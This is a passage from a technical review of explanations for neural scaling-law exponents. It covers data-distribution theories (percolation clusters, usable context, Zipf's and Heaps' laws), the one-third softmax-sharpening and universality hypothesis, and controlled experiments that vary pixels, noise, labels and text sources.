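Without an independent way to identify the units, the explanation is close to circular. Any data exponent between 0 and 1 corresponds to some value of a, and a power law in the curve is weak evidence of one in the data, since Barkeshli and colleagues obtained power-law curves from data without power laws. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) restates the idea in general terms, describing a frontier of learned patterns that moves into the tail as resources grow. It also assumes that the patterns' frequencies follow a power law.

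### Clusters of related inputs

In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) tries to derive the power law instead of assuming it. Brill models the data space as a grid of points in d dimensions. Two neighbouring points are connected if the same rule works for both, so that a learner can generalise from one to the other. Clusters of connected points serve as the quanta. Because the format of the input has no special relation to the rules behind the data, Brill treats the connections as random, each present with probability p.

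Percolation theory, a branch of statistical physics, describes such random clusters. All clusters are finite when p is below a critical value, and one cluster spans the grid when p is above it. At the critical value, for any d of at least 6, the number of clusters with s points falls as s^(-5/2), and each large cluster has a fractal dimension of 4.

Brill derives a = 1 from these facts, which makes the data exponent 1/2. Learning the rule within a cluster also takes data, and as in the manifold argument, the error there falls with an exponent c/4, where c is 2 for nearest-neighbour prediction and 4 for a piecewise linear network. The total loss is roughly the sum of a term in n^(-1/2) for undiscovered clusters and a term in n^(-c/4) for clusters not yet learned well. The term that falls more slowly dominates at large n. When c = 4, this is the term for undiscovered clusters, so the learning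 curve reflects the sizes of the clusters. If p is well above the critical value, a single cluster contains most of the data and the manifold argument applies to it alone, so the model includes both discrete skills and smooth manifolds as special cases.

The derivation of a = 1 has a weak step. Brill takes a cluster's rank to be proportional to the share of all points that lie in clusters at least as large. That share falls as s^(-1/2), where s is the cluster's size, so the size of the kth cluster is proportional to k^(-2). But a cluster's rank is the number of clusters at least as large, which falls as s^(-3/2) and gives sizes proportional to k^(-2/3). Those sizes fall too slowly for the argument to produce a declining power law. Brill's ranking is right if we pick each cluster by choosing a random point and taking the cluster around it, which is how the simulations work.

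In those simulations, a form of nearest-neighbour regression closely followed the predicted curve across 50 random datasets. Brill supplied the learner with each point's cluster and the full map of connections, and fitted a separate scale factor for each cluster. The result confirms the calculation of a learning curve from cluster sizes, but a network would have to discover the clusters itself.

Brill compares the predicted exponent of 0.5 with the Chinchilla values of 0.28 and 0.37 and suggests that language models could still learn somewhat more efficiently from data. The prediction is the same for every high-dimensional dataset near the critical value, so it does not explain why measured exponents differ between datasets. No mechanism pushes p to the critical value either, but Brill suggests that people choose datasets from which learning is feasible and useful, and that these tend to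 lie near that value.

### Usable context

Frequencies that follow a power law do not always set the learning curve's exponent. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studies artificial grammars in which some rules are much more common than others. The distribution of the rules determined the exponent when the task was to classify a whole string. In next-token prediction, it affected only local details of the curve, so some other property of the text had to set the overall slope.

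*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this property is how far back in the text a model can usefully look. More training data makes weaker and more distant dependencies detectable, which lengthens the usable context. The theory needs two measurements of the text. In the notation used here, m is the number of tokens of context and n is the number of training tokens.

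The first is how quickly extra context reduces uncertainty. Let H_m be the average uncertainty about the next token, in nats, for a perfect predictor that knows the previous m tokens. As m grows, H_m falls towards a limit H_∞, the irreducible loss. The exponent γ describes the approach:

H_m - H_∞ is proportional to m^(-γ).

The second is how quickly tokens become independent as the distance between them grows. For any two tokens, we take the probability that the second occurs m positions after the first and subtract the product of their separate probabilities. These differences form a table with one row and one column per vocabulary item. The table's largest singular value measures the strongest correlation at distance m, and it falls as m^(-β).

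A learner has to estimate the correlations from its training text. With n tokens, the sampling noise in the estimates is of order n^(-1/2). A correlation at distance m stands out only if m^(-β) is larger than this noise, so the usable context m* is about

m* ≈ n^(1/(2β)).

The paper writes this quantity as n*(P), with P for the number of training tokens. If the learner makes good use of everything up to this distance and nothing beyond it, its loss is about H_m at m = m*. The excess loss is then proportional to (m*)^(-γ), which is

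n^(-γ/(2β)).

Both exponents are properties of the text, so the formula has no constant to fit to the learning curve. Cagnetta and colleagues measured them for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories the predicted exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88) = 0.185, and for WikiText it is 0.265/(2 × 0.94) = 0.141.

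| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, decay of uncertainty | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β, decay of correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Growth in data that doubles the usable context | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Growth in data that halves the excess loss | 43 | 137 |

On TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much data (2^(2 × 0.88)) and lowers the excess loss by 20 per cent.

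### Learning within the usable context

Detecting a correlation between two tokens is much easier than learning what follows every combination of 30 tokens. The theory assumes that a network nevertheless learns to use the tokens at a given distance soon after correlations at that distance become detectable. Specifically, the remaining error from poor use of those tokens must fall as n^(-δ), with δ larger than γ/(2β). If δ is smaller, the learning curve's exponent is δ instead of γ/(2β).

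Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks, kernel methods and models that count strings of tokens, because these learn more slowly as the context grows. They tested it on a transformer trained on TinyStories by examining the loss on tokens with 1 to 12 tokens of context, using only training sets at least ten times larger than the detection threshold. For each context length, they estimated the limiting loss and fitted a curve to how the loss approached it. Every fitted δ was above 0.185. The test supports the assumption for short contexts in one type of network, though the fits depend on the estimated limits.

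The theory's explanation of the exponent thus assumes that deep networks can learn the structure inside the usable context, without explaining why they can. The Random Hierarchy Model gives one example of data in which correlations lead a deep network to the hidden structure, but it does not settle whether the same process works in English.

### Tests on trained networks

Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks from scratch on portions of each collection, repeating the text for several passes and tuning the training settings for each portion. They used GPT-2-style transformers on both collections, with two ways of encoding a token's position, and LLaMA-style transformers on TinyStories. The main network had 98 million parameters. They also tested larger networks and used them where they lowered the loss, so that data rather than model size limited performance. Here n counts distinct tokens,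 unlike in many large language-model training runs.

One prediction of the theory is that the learning curves for different context lengths are rescaled copies of one another. The curves for tokens with little context flatten early and at a high loss, while those for tokens with more context keep falling for longer. If we multiply the loss at context length m by m^γ and divide n by m^(2β), all the curves should fall on a single curve.

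The curves nearly aligned on both TinyStories and WikiText. This test is more demanding than matching a single slope, because two numbers measured beforehand, β and γ, have to align a whole family of curves. For the GPT-2-style networks, the match became visibly worse when β was set outside its error range, or when γ was set outside 0.31 to 0.34 on TinyStories or 0.23 to 0.30 on WikiText. Cagnetta and colleagues judged the match by eye.

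The LLaMA-style networks were an exception. Their curves aligned best with β around 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. The formula gives an exponent of 0.25 when β is 0.65, but the slope of their overall learning curve was still compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

The other prediction is the slope of the overall learning curve. For each n, Cagnetta and colleagues took the lowest loss among networks with different maximum context lengths. They then fitted a power law to these losses, starting with the smallest training sets. The table gives 95 per cent intervals for the fitted exponent. The predicted ranges are plus or minus one standard error.

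| Training-set sizes in the fit | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted range | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.116 to 0.166 |
| First 5 | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| First 8 | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.160 |
| First 10 | 0.163 to 0.181 | |
| First 12 | 0.149 to 0.175 | |

All the intervals overlap the predictions, and the theory correctly predicts the smaller exponent for WikiText. On TinyStories, however, the fitted exponent decreases as the fit includes larger training sets. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the prediction to break down when the usable context approaches the maximum length a network can read. An irreducible loss would also lower the fitted exponent.

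### The missing floor

The derivation concerns the loss above H_∞, but in their main measurements Cagnetta and colleagues used the total loss, without subtracting H_∞. They used it to fit γ from how the loss varies with context length, to align the curves by rescaling, and to fit the overall learning curve. They estimated limiting losses only in the test of fast learning.

The comparison can still succeed because the same floor flattens both curves. If the loss depends on n only through the usable context, then the slope of the total loss against n is the slope of the total loss against m divided by 2β, whatever the floor is. The experiments therefore support the proposed link between context and data, but they do not establish that the excess loss falls with an exponent of 0.185. If half the loss in the measured range were irreducible, the excess loss would fall twice as steeply, with an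 exponent of 0.37. So 0.185 and 0.141 are not directly comparable with the Chinchilla exponents, which describe excess loss.

### How far the measurements reach

Cagnetta and colleagues used trained networks to measure γ, because no text is long enough to count what follows every 16-token context. They estimated H_m from the loss of networks trained on the largest portion of text. This does not make the prediction circular, because γ describes how loss varies with context length at one training-set size, while the learning curve describes how it varies with training-set size. Other methods, including a non-neural one that looks up matching strings in the corpus, gave similar curves. But forecasting the learning curve for a new collection of text would first require training a good model on it.

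The fitted ranges are also short. The estimate of γ uses the first 16 context lengths on TinyStories and the first three on WikiText, where only those three had clearly settled. Correlations in WikiText follow one power law up to a distance of about 32 tokens and a different one beyond it, and the estimate of β uses six distances from the first range. Since the predicted exponent depends on β, it should change once the usable context exceeds about 32 tokens.

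In all these experiments the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues acknowledge that the theory may not extend to current models, which train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that in many texts the uncertainty about what comes next keeps falling as the context grows to at least about 10,000 characters, and that models learn this long-range structure only gradually during training. If β stayed at 0.88, extending the usable context from 30 tokens to 2,500 (roughly 10,000 characters) would take about 2,400 times as much data.

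### From Zipf's law to the exponent

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, reaches a power law in n without any assumption about the strength of correlations. The argument links four regularities:

1. By Zipf's law, the kth most common word has a frequency proportional to k^(-z), with z slightly above 1.
2. A text of n words then contains a number of different words proportional to n^b, with b = 1/z. This is Heaps' law.
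3. If each new word brings some new information, the total information in the text is a constant amount per word plus a part that grows as n^b. This is Hilberg's hypothesis.
4. The extra part is what a learner can pick up and reuse. Per word, it shrinks as n^(b-1), and so does the excess loss.

The data exponent is therefore 1 - b. Dębowski illustrates the steps with an artificial source, the Santa Fe process, in which each token contains the number of a fact and whether that fact is true. Whether a fact is true never changes, so it is surprising only the first time the fact appears. Hutter's model is the same process. With z = 1 + a, the exponent 1 - 1/z equals a/(1+a), as before.

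Deriving a numerical exponent from Zipf's law is the weakest step, because z is near 1 for novel-sized texts, which would make b close to 1 and the exponent close to 0. Direct counts of the vocabulary instead give b of about 0.8. Estimates of Hilberg's exponent from compressing large collections of text also give about 0.8, and Dębowski's predicted exponent of 0.2 comes from these estimates. Dębowski notes that 0.2 is far from the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured. But their fit did not include a loss floor, and 0.2 is within the range of the fits to excess loss, which run from 0.16 to about 0.6.

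Hilberg's hypothesis is closely related to the first assumption of the usable-context theory. If the extra information in m tokens grows as m^b, the uncertainty about the next token approaches its limit as m^(b-1), so γ = 1 - b. Dębowski's exponent is γ itself, while Cagnetta and colleagues divide γ by 2β, so the two exponents agree only if β = 0.5. Without that division, the measured values of γ would give slopes of 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText, well above every interval in the experiments.

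A likely reason is that a learner needs to see a fact only once in the Santa Fe process, whereas most regularities in real text are statistical, and a learner needs many examples to separate them from noise. The comparison also assumes that one power law holds over a very wide range of text lengths, since γ is estimated from contexts of a few tokens and Hilberg's exponent from whole collections.

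## The view that training and architecture set the exponent

The explanations so far derive the exponent from the data or the target. Liu and Gore argue that in current language models it comes from how the models are built and trained. They propose that the loss follows

L = E + A/τ^(1/3) + B/w + C/ℓ,

where E is the irreducible loss, τ is the training time, w is the width (how many numbers represent each token inside the network) and ℓ is the number of layers. In this formula the exponents are fixed, and the data mainly change the coefficients A, B and C. Liu and Gore call the idea neural scaling universality, after the physics of phase transitions, where very different systems can share the same exponents. They present it as a hypothesis and give each term its own mechanism.

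### Sharpening a softmax

The final layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum. Putting nearly all the probability on one token requires large differences between logits, so the model's weights have to grow.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, studied this growth in a one-layer student network that learns to copy a one-layer teacher with 128 possible outputs. The student's weights soon pointed in roughly the same direction as the teacher's, and after that they mainly grew. The derivation assumes that the directions match exactly. Only the typical size of the student's logits, β, is then left to learn. If the teacher's logits have a much larger size β*, the teacher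 puts almost all the probability on one option, and the law follows in four steps:

1. Suppose the student's top logit exceeds the next one by β × g on some input. The loss on that input is about ln(1 + e^(-βg)), which is negligible unless g is smaller than about 1/β.
2. If the gap g has a positive density ρ at zero, so that near-ties do occur, a share of inputs proportional to 1/β still contributes. Averaging over g gives a loss of about (π²/12) × ρ/β.
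3. Gradient descent increases β at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is proportional to 1/β². Solving dβ/dτ = c/β² gives β³ = 3cτ, so β grows as τ^(1/3).
4. The loss is proportional to 1/β, so it falls as τ^(-1/3).

Halving the loss means doubling the logits, which takes eight times as long. Liu and colleagues derive the 1/β in step 2 with a series expansion from statistical physics. Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026) derived the same law by a different method in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, and the account in terms of near-ties is closer to theirs. In a numerical check with β* = 100, the loss fell as β^(-1.15) and its slope as β^(-2.26), which implies a time exponent of 0.35.

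The data still matter in this derivation, because the target has to be sharply peaked. The power law holds only while β is above a threshold that depends on the number of options and well below β*. Liu and colleagues estimate that next-token distributions are at least as peaked as those from random logits with a β* of 6.87, and they put the threshold at 4.55. β takes only 3.4 times as long to reach 6.87 as to reach 4.55. Unless the true distributions are much more peaked than this minimum, the output layer alone can produce a power law over only a short stretch of training.

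The exponent also depends on how common near-ties are. If their density scales as g^q near g = 0, the same four steps give an exponent of (1+q)/(3+q). This is 1/3 for q = 0 and 1/2 for q = 1, and it approaches 1 as q grows and near-ties become extremely rare.

### Attention as the bottleneck

In the Pythia models, the output logits grew at about the predicted rate and then stopped, while the loss kept falling as τ^(-1/3). Liu and colleagues suggested that the weights were still rotating. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) instead places the bottleneck in attention, where a softmax sets how much weight each earlier token receives. In Pythia's largest model, the logits of some attention heads kept growing at close to τ^(1/3) late in training, and the density of near-ties in these heads stayed above zero as the gap between logits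 went to zero.

They then trained a model of 160 million parameters to match the logits of an already trained one under squared error, which bypasses the output softmax. The output logits levelled off, but some attention logits kept growing, and the tail of the loss still had an exponent near one third. The output softmax therefore cannot be the only bottleneck. This is good evidence for the general mechanism, but it also shows that a matching exponent is weak evidence about the cause, because an explanation based on the output layer had seemed to fit one third just as well.

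### Width and depth

A language model represents far more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them must overlap, which is called superposition. Reading out one feature then picks up a little of the others. In w dimensions, the squared overlap of two random directions averages 1/w, so the error should fall as 1/w. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found this exponent in a small network that compresses many features into few dimensions. It held for many frequency distributions, but if the frequency of the ith feature falls as i^(-s) with s above 1.5, the exponent becomes 2(s-1), which depends on the data. Tokens have s near 1, below that threshold, and the measured width exponent across four families of open language models was 0.91 ± 0.04. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), concludes that these measurements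 support a particular interpretation of the output layer but do not identify what makes the loss fall throughout the network.

For depth, the argument is that layers reduce error by averaging. If each of ℓ layers estimates the same change with independent errors, the squared error of the average falls as 1/ℓ. If the layers were instead small steps along a smooth path, the error would eventually fall as 1/ℓ³. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, found that the middle layers of a Pythia model change 99.6 per cent of tokens by similar small amounts, and that successive changes are only weakly correlated. This fits averaging better than a smooth path. It also conflicts with the idea that each layer handles a higher level of a hierarchy, though groups of layers could still do different jobs and average within each group. Liu and colleagues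 concede they cannot rule out other mechanisms with the same exponent.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, tested the role of the softmax. They trained simplified transformers to average the labels of the two context examples most similar to a new input. With softmax attention, the loss approached its floor roughly as 1/ℓ for every data spectrum they tried. Without the softmax, the loss stopped improving after one or two layers, at a level that depended on the spectrum. On an easier copying task, the softmax model needed only one layer, while the depth exponent of the model without softmax changed with the data. In these experiments, the softmax removed the dependence on the data that earlier theories predict.

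The number of parameters, M, is roughly proportional to w²ℓ. For a given M, the loss is lowest when depth is proportional to width, and both terms then fall as M^(-1/3).

### From training time to examples

Training time τ here is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. If training uses each example once, the number of examples n is the number of steps times the number of examples per step (the batch size). With a constant batch size and comparable learning rates, n is proportional to τ, and the excess loss of a large model falls as n^(-1/3). Neither the input dimension d nor the intrinsic dimension k appears in the exponent.

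But larger runs usually use larger batches, and Liu and Gore note that the learning rate should then grow as the square root of the batch size. If the batch size grew as n^(1/2), τ would grow only as n^(3/4), and the data exponent would be 1/4. The learning-rate schedule within a run also matters. In the model of Kühn and colleagues, a learning rate that falls as the inverse square root of the step number lowers the loss exponent from 1/3 to 1/6 and raises the exponent of the classification error from 1/3 to 5/12. So even if the exponent in τ is universal, the exponent in n depends on how people train.

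Kühn and colleagues also show how the one-third law can coexist with power laws in the data. If a task consists of many sub-tasks whose frequencies fall as i^(-(1+a)), the total error falls with the smaller of two exponents, 1/3 and a/(1+a), which is the exponent from Hutter's lookup table. The softmax sets the exponent when a is above 1/2, but when a is below 1/2, the rare sub-tasks set it and the error falls more slowly than under the one-third law.

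### Fixed and free exponents

The table gives the exponents Liu and Gore obtained when they let them vary. It also includes an earlier fit to the Chinchilla runs, from the work on depth.

| Runs | Points used | Time or data | Width | Depth | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four models | Checkpoints after the first one or two | 0.31 to 0.37 (time) | | | |
| Chinchilla, Liu and Gore | 235 of 245, without the smallest training sets | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | |
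| Chinchilla, Liu and colleagues | About 200 | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | |
| Farseer, Liu and Gore | 324 of 404, without the highest losses | 0.349 ± 0.009 | | | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The values are close to the predictions, which are 1/3 for time, data and model size, and 1 for width and depth. But the two Chinchilla fits differ by 0.04 in the data exponent, four times the stated error of either. The Pythia fits provide little evidence about width and depth, because Liu and Gore estimated three constants from the final losses of only six models, leaving out the two smallest.

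The Farseer result depends heavily on excluding some runs. Videau and colleagues found much smaller data exponents for Farseer, and dropping the 80 runs with the highest losses probably explains much of the difference. Liu and Gore have a reason to drop them, since the theory describes only well-trained models. Their choice of how many to drop is harder to defend. They picked the cutoff that gave the smallest average standard error in a fit with the exponents fixed at the predicted values, which favours points that agree with the prediction.

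### Steps or unique data

If the loss falls slowly because a softmax sharpens slowly, the number of training steps limits progress. Liu and Gore conclude that once a dataset is large and varied enough, further gains may come from more steps, possibly on repeated data, rather than from more unique data.

Single-pass runs cannot test whether training steps or unique data limit the loss, but runs that repeat their data can. In the multi-pass runs of Cagnetta and colleagues, the loss still fell as a power of the number of distinct tokens. Kaplan and colleagues ended some runs once the test loss stopped improving, and more steps on the same text would presumably not have helped those runs. Unique data can clearly be the limit on small datasets, but steps could still be the limit on current training sets, which are far larger. A direct test would be to train for another pass over the same text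 and measure how much of the predicted improvement appears on unseen text.

A law about training time does not describe how much a network can learn from a finite dataset. The term A/τ^(1/3) approaches zero as τ grows, but more training cannot determine the sign of a bump in a cell that contains no examples. A complete formula would need another term for the error from whatever the examples leave undetermined.

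The derivation also starts when most of the learning is over, because the student can represent the teacher exactly and aligns with it early in training. Deep networks could barely learn the parity version of the Random Hierarchy Model, so there they have no correct answer for the softmax to sharpen. Similarly, the dimension is missing from the exponent because the teacher's logits are weighted sums of the inputs, which are easy to learn in any dimension. In the model of Kühn and colleagues, doubling the input dimension doubles the number of examples needed for a given loss but leaves the slope unchanged. The one-third law therefore assumes that networks can learn the task, and it may explain the exponent when they can.

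### Early and late training

Liu and Gore accept that exponents can also come from the data, as they do in many kernel and linear models and in theories of skills or manifolds. They object mainly that nobody has firmly connected these simplified settings to the training of real language models. They suggest that both accounts could be right at different stages of training. Early on, the output distributions are fairly flat and the exponent depends on the data, as in the usable-context theory of Cagnetta and colleagues. Later, the distributions become peaked and the one-third law applies.

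This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since any small exponent could be a sign of too little training. Researchers could avoid this problem by using the growth of the attention logits to decide where the late stage begins. They could then choose which points to fit without looking at the loss.

Liu and Gore also expect other sets of fixed exponents to exist. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with a superposition bottleneck has a training-time exponent of about 1, whatever the statistics of the data.

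Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, treats fixed exponents as a null hypothesis. Wang lists studies in which changing the optimiser or data left the exponents roughly constant, and others in which changing the architecture or training method altered them. Liu and Gore predict that reusing a transformer's layers in a loop changes only the coefficients, but Wang cites a looped language model whose loss falls more steeply with computation than that of a matched model without loops. The two models also differ in width and attention settings, so looping may not be the cause. Wang proposes training two systems on each of two tasks. If the system with the larger exponent on one task has the smaller exponent on the other, the exponent depends on how well the system suits the task.

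## What moves the exponent when one thing is changed

Most of the exponents so far come from training runs that differ in data, network and training procedure at once. Experiments that change one factor and hold the others fixed can better distinguish between the explanations. The table gives each explanation's prediction for the data exponent α.

| View | More pixels, same pictures | Different inputs | Different labels, same inputs | Different deep network or optimiser |
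|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimension d sets the rate | Falls | No change at fixed d | Depends on smoothness | No gain beyond the bound |
| Few intrinsic dimensions k | No change | Depends on k | No change for generic labels | Little change |
| Few features | No change | Depends on the features' spectrum | Depends on the labels' power | Depends on whether features adapt |
| Locality and hierarchy | No change | Depends on local clues | Depends on the labels' structure | Depends on how well the layout suits the task |
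| Power laws in the data | No change | Depends on the power laws | Depends on how rare the needed skills are | No change |
| Training and architecture | No change | No change, about 1/3 | No change | Depends on the softmax and the schedule |

The first row uses the worst-case rate as a forecast, which the theorem does not justify. The table has no column for choosing which examples to keep, because every view assumes that examples are drawn at random.

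### More pixels

When Pope and colleagues enlarged generated colour pictures from 16 to 256 pixels on a side, the learning curves hardly changed. If the exponent were 2/(2+d), it would have fallen from 0.0026 to 0.00001.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experiment shows only that the number of pixels is the wrong value for d. Copying each pixel 256 times multiplies every distance between two pictures by 16, and padding pictures with black pixels leaves every distance unchanged. Neither change alters which picture is nearest, so even the nearest-neighbour rule would make the same predictions. The enlarged pictures also don't fill the larger space, so Stone's theorem does not predict slower learning for them.

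Real images give a similar result. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, studied networks that detect disease in X-ray, MRI and CT images. With 1,750 training images, accuracy hardly depended on whether the images were 32 or 512 pixels on a side. They made this comparison at only one training-set size, so it does not give an exponent.

Changing the resolution of images can move the exponent if it changes the information in them. Bahri and colleagues shrank MNIST digits by averaging neighbouring pixels to vary the spectrum of a kernel. For random targets, the data exponent followed how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fell, as the fixed-feature theory predicts.

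### Different and noisier inputs

Bahri and colleagues also trained Wide ResNets, convolutional networks with many channels per layer, on subsets of several standard image sets. The exponent differed between the sets. The loss fell as the number of training images n grew, even though every run lasted 78,125 steps, so a law about training time cannot explain the exponent for these image classifiers.

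Switching datasets changes both the images and the labels. To change only the images, Bahri and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 and kept the labels. The exponent depended strongly on the amount of noise.

This supports the views that tie the exponent to the inputs, but it doesn't fit the simplest version of the manifold argument. Independent noise in every pixel, however weak, gives the images all 3,072 dimensions, so 4/k would drop to 0.0013 as soon as any noise was added. A gradual dependence on the noise level is easier to explain if the relevant dimension is the one at the scale of the gaps between examples.

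The fixed-feature view explains the change in exponent differently: noise adds the same variance in every direction, which flattens the spectrum. Noise can also hide the object in some pictures, which raises the irreducible loss and flattens the curve of the total loss. The change in exponent alone is not enough to distinguish these effects.

### Merged classes

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs. Bahri and colleagues grouped them into broader categories and trained the same network on the new labels. The loss depended on the number of categories, but the exponent did not visibly change. They suggest that the networks mostly learn the structure of the images, whatever the classification task.

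The manifold view and the fixed-feature view both predict this result. The label for a merged class is the sum of its members' labels, so if the power of each original label falls as i^(-a) along the list of features, the power of the sum normally falls at the same rate. In the Random Hierarchy Model, too, the number of classes multiplies the number of examples needed without changing the exponent. Merging classes therefore does little to distinguish these views, but it shows that the number of classes does not set the exponent.

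Changing the labels can change the exponent if it alters their structure enough, as Sharma and Kaplan found for a sum of three-input functions. Merging "leopard" and "tiger" into "big cat" alters the structure much less.

### How sharply the labels change

Konz and Mazurowski compared seven medical image sets with four sets of ordinary images. They trained six convolutional networks on two-class tasks with 500 to 1,750 examples. When the intrinsic dimension k was similar and the number of training examples n was the same, the networks usually had a much higher loss on the medical images.

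Their explanation is that labels change more sharply in medical datasets than in ordinary ones. A small tumour can change the label of a breast scan while leaving most of the image unchanged. They define label sharpness K as the Lipschitz constant of the true labels. To estimate it, they take 1,000 images, find the closest two with different labels and divide 1 by the distance between them. The estimate was around 2.5 × 10^-4 for medical datasets and 1 × 10^-4 for ordinary ones.

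They then put K into the bound of Bahri and colleagues, which makes the loss roughly proportional to

K × n^(-1/k).

In this formula, sharper labels raise the whole learning curve without changing its exponent. Konz and Mazurowski report a steeper "scaling rate" for medical images, but they use the term for how fast the loss grows with k, not how fast it falls with n.

Including K improved the fit for all six networks. This is only moderate support for the formula, because any quantity that is higher for medical images would have improved the fit. The formula also requires an empty gap between the two classes. If images of one class change continuously into images of the other, the label jumps from 0 to 1 over an arbitrarily small distance, and K is infinite.

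A better test changes the task but not the type of image. On CT scans of the head, K was 2.1 × 10^-4 for detecting any bleeding and 1.45 × 10^-4 for detecting one particular kind, so the formula predicts a loss 1.45 times higher on the first task. All six networks were less accurate on the first task, but only four had a higher loss on it. One of the other two had a loss of 0.51 on the first task and 0.90 on the second.

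The main experiments cover too small a range to measure an exponent. At k = 16, the formula predicts that loss will fall by only 8 per cent between 500 and 1,750 examples. Konz and Mazurowski also trained on 9,250 examples from two datasets with k between 15 and 17, a pair of CIFAR-10 classes and the CheXpert chest X-rays. Between 1,000 and 9,250 examples, the losses fell with slopes of 0.52 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10, depending on the network, and 0.05 to 0.25 on CheXpert.

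If sharpness only multiplied the loss, the slopes would be about the same. They differ, so either k and K together do not determine the learning curve, or the X-ray task has a substantial irreducible loss. Three of the networks ended at a loss of 0.60 on the X-rays, not far below the 0.69 that guessing gives. If 0.55 of that were irreducible, one network's slope would rise from 0.05 to 0.38. The comparison therefore does not establish that medical images have a smaller exponent.

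### Simpler sources of text

For language, Barkeshli and colleagues changed the source of the sequences. In most of their experiments, they trained a two-layer transformer on each sequence once, and they included an irreducible loss in every fit.

The simplest data source is a random walk on a graph with 8,192 nodes and 53,292 randomly placed edges. Each node has about 13 neighbours, and the walk moves to one of them at random. The neural network has to predict the next node, so it only needs to learn which nodes are connected. All nodes are about equally common, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially, so the data contain no power law.

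Other sources are closer to language. Barkeshli and colleagues counted pairs of adjacent tokens in FineWeb-edu, a collection of educational web text. They dropped pairs that occurred five times or fewer, which left about 33 million, and used the counts to generate sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. They also trained one- and two-layer transformers on the real text and used the text these models generated as training data.

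The uncertainties in the table are standard deviations across model sizes for the data exponent and across training-set sizes for the model-size exponent.

| Source | Estimated irreducible loss | Data exponent | Model-size exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, about 1,000 nodes | | 0.68 ± 0.02 | 0.67 ± 0.13 |
| Random walk, 8,192 nodes | | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 1.03 ± 0.13 |
| Same graph, unequal step probabilities | | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.93 ± 0.08 |
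| Token pairs | 5.40 | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 0.98 ± 0.10 |
| Output of a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.47 ± 0.06 | 0.55 ± 0.06 |
| Output of a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.46 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.09 |
| FineWeb-edu | 3.18 | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.35 ± 0.06 |

On the larger graph, a power law fit the loss as a function of n with about 1/24 the squared error of an exponential curve. This is good evidence that, at least over the measured range, a learning curve can follow a power law that does not come from a power law in the data.

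None of the formulas for language explains the exponent of 0.75. The usable-context theory does not apply, since only the current node helps predict the next one. A lookup table would finish learning soon after n passed the number of possible steps, because all the steps are about equally common. Counting the steps would give an excess loss that falls as 1/n, so the transformer learns more slowly than this simple method. The softmax argument predicts an exponent of one third, which is too low, though the argument may not apply to a walk whose next step is spread evenly over 13 nodes.

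As the source becomes more complex, from token pairs to real text, the data exponent stays between 0.46 and 0.55, while the model-size exponent falls from 0.98 to 0.35. Part of that fall comes from using different training settings for real text. With the settings used for the other sources, the model-size exponent on real text was about 0.5. The complexity of the source therefore affected the benefit of a larger model, but had little visible effect on the benefit of more data.

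This stability is hard to reconcile with theories that derive the data exponent from text statistics, because sequences built from token pairs lack the long-range structure of real text. It is more consistent with a universal exponent, but the shared value is about 0.5 (0.51 on real text, in single-pass training with a fitted floor), well above one third. Some differences may also have gone undetected because the learner was weak. Training on the output of a four-layer transformer gave nearly the same results as training on that of a two-layer one, and Barkeshli and colleagues suspect that a two-layer network cannot distinguish between the two sources.

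### Which examples to keep

A learning curve also depends on how the researcher chooses the n examples. Suppose the target is a threshold on the line from 0 to 1. With random examples, the gap between the nearest examples on either side of the threshold shrinks only as 1/n. If the learner can request the label at the midpoint of the gap, each request halves the gap, so it shrinks as 2^(-n) even though the target and the inputs are the same.

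Data pruning discards the less useful examples from a large pool to get some of this benefit. Sorscher and colleagues reported in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) that pruning can make the error fall faster than a power law, both in theory and in experiments.

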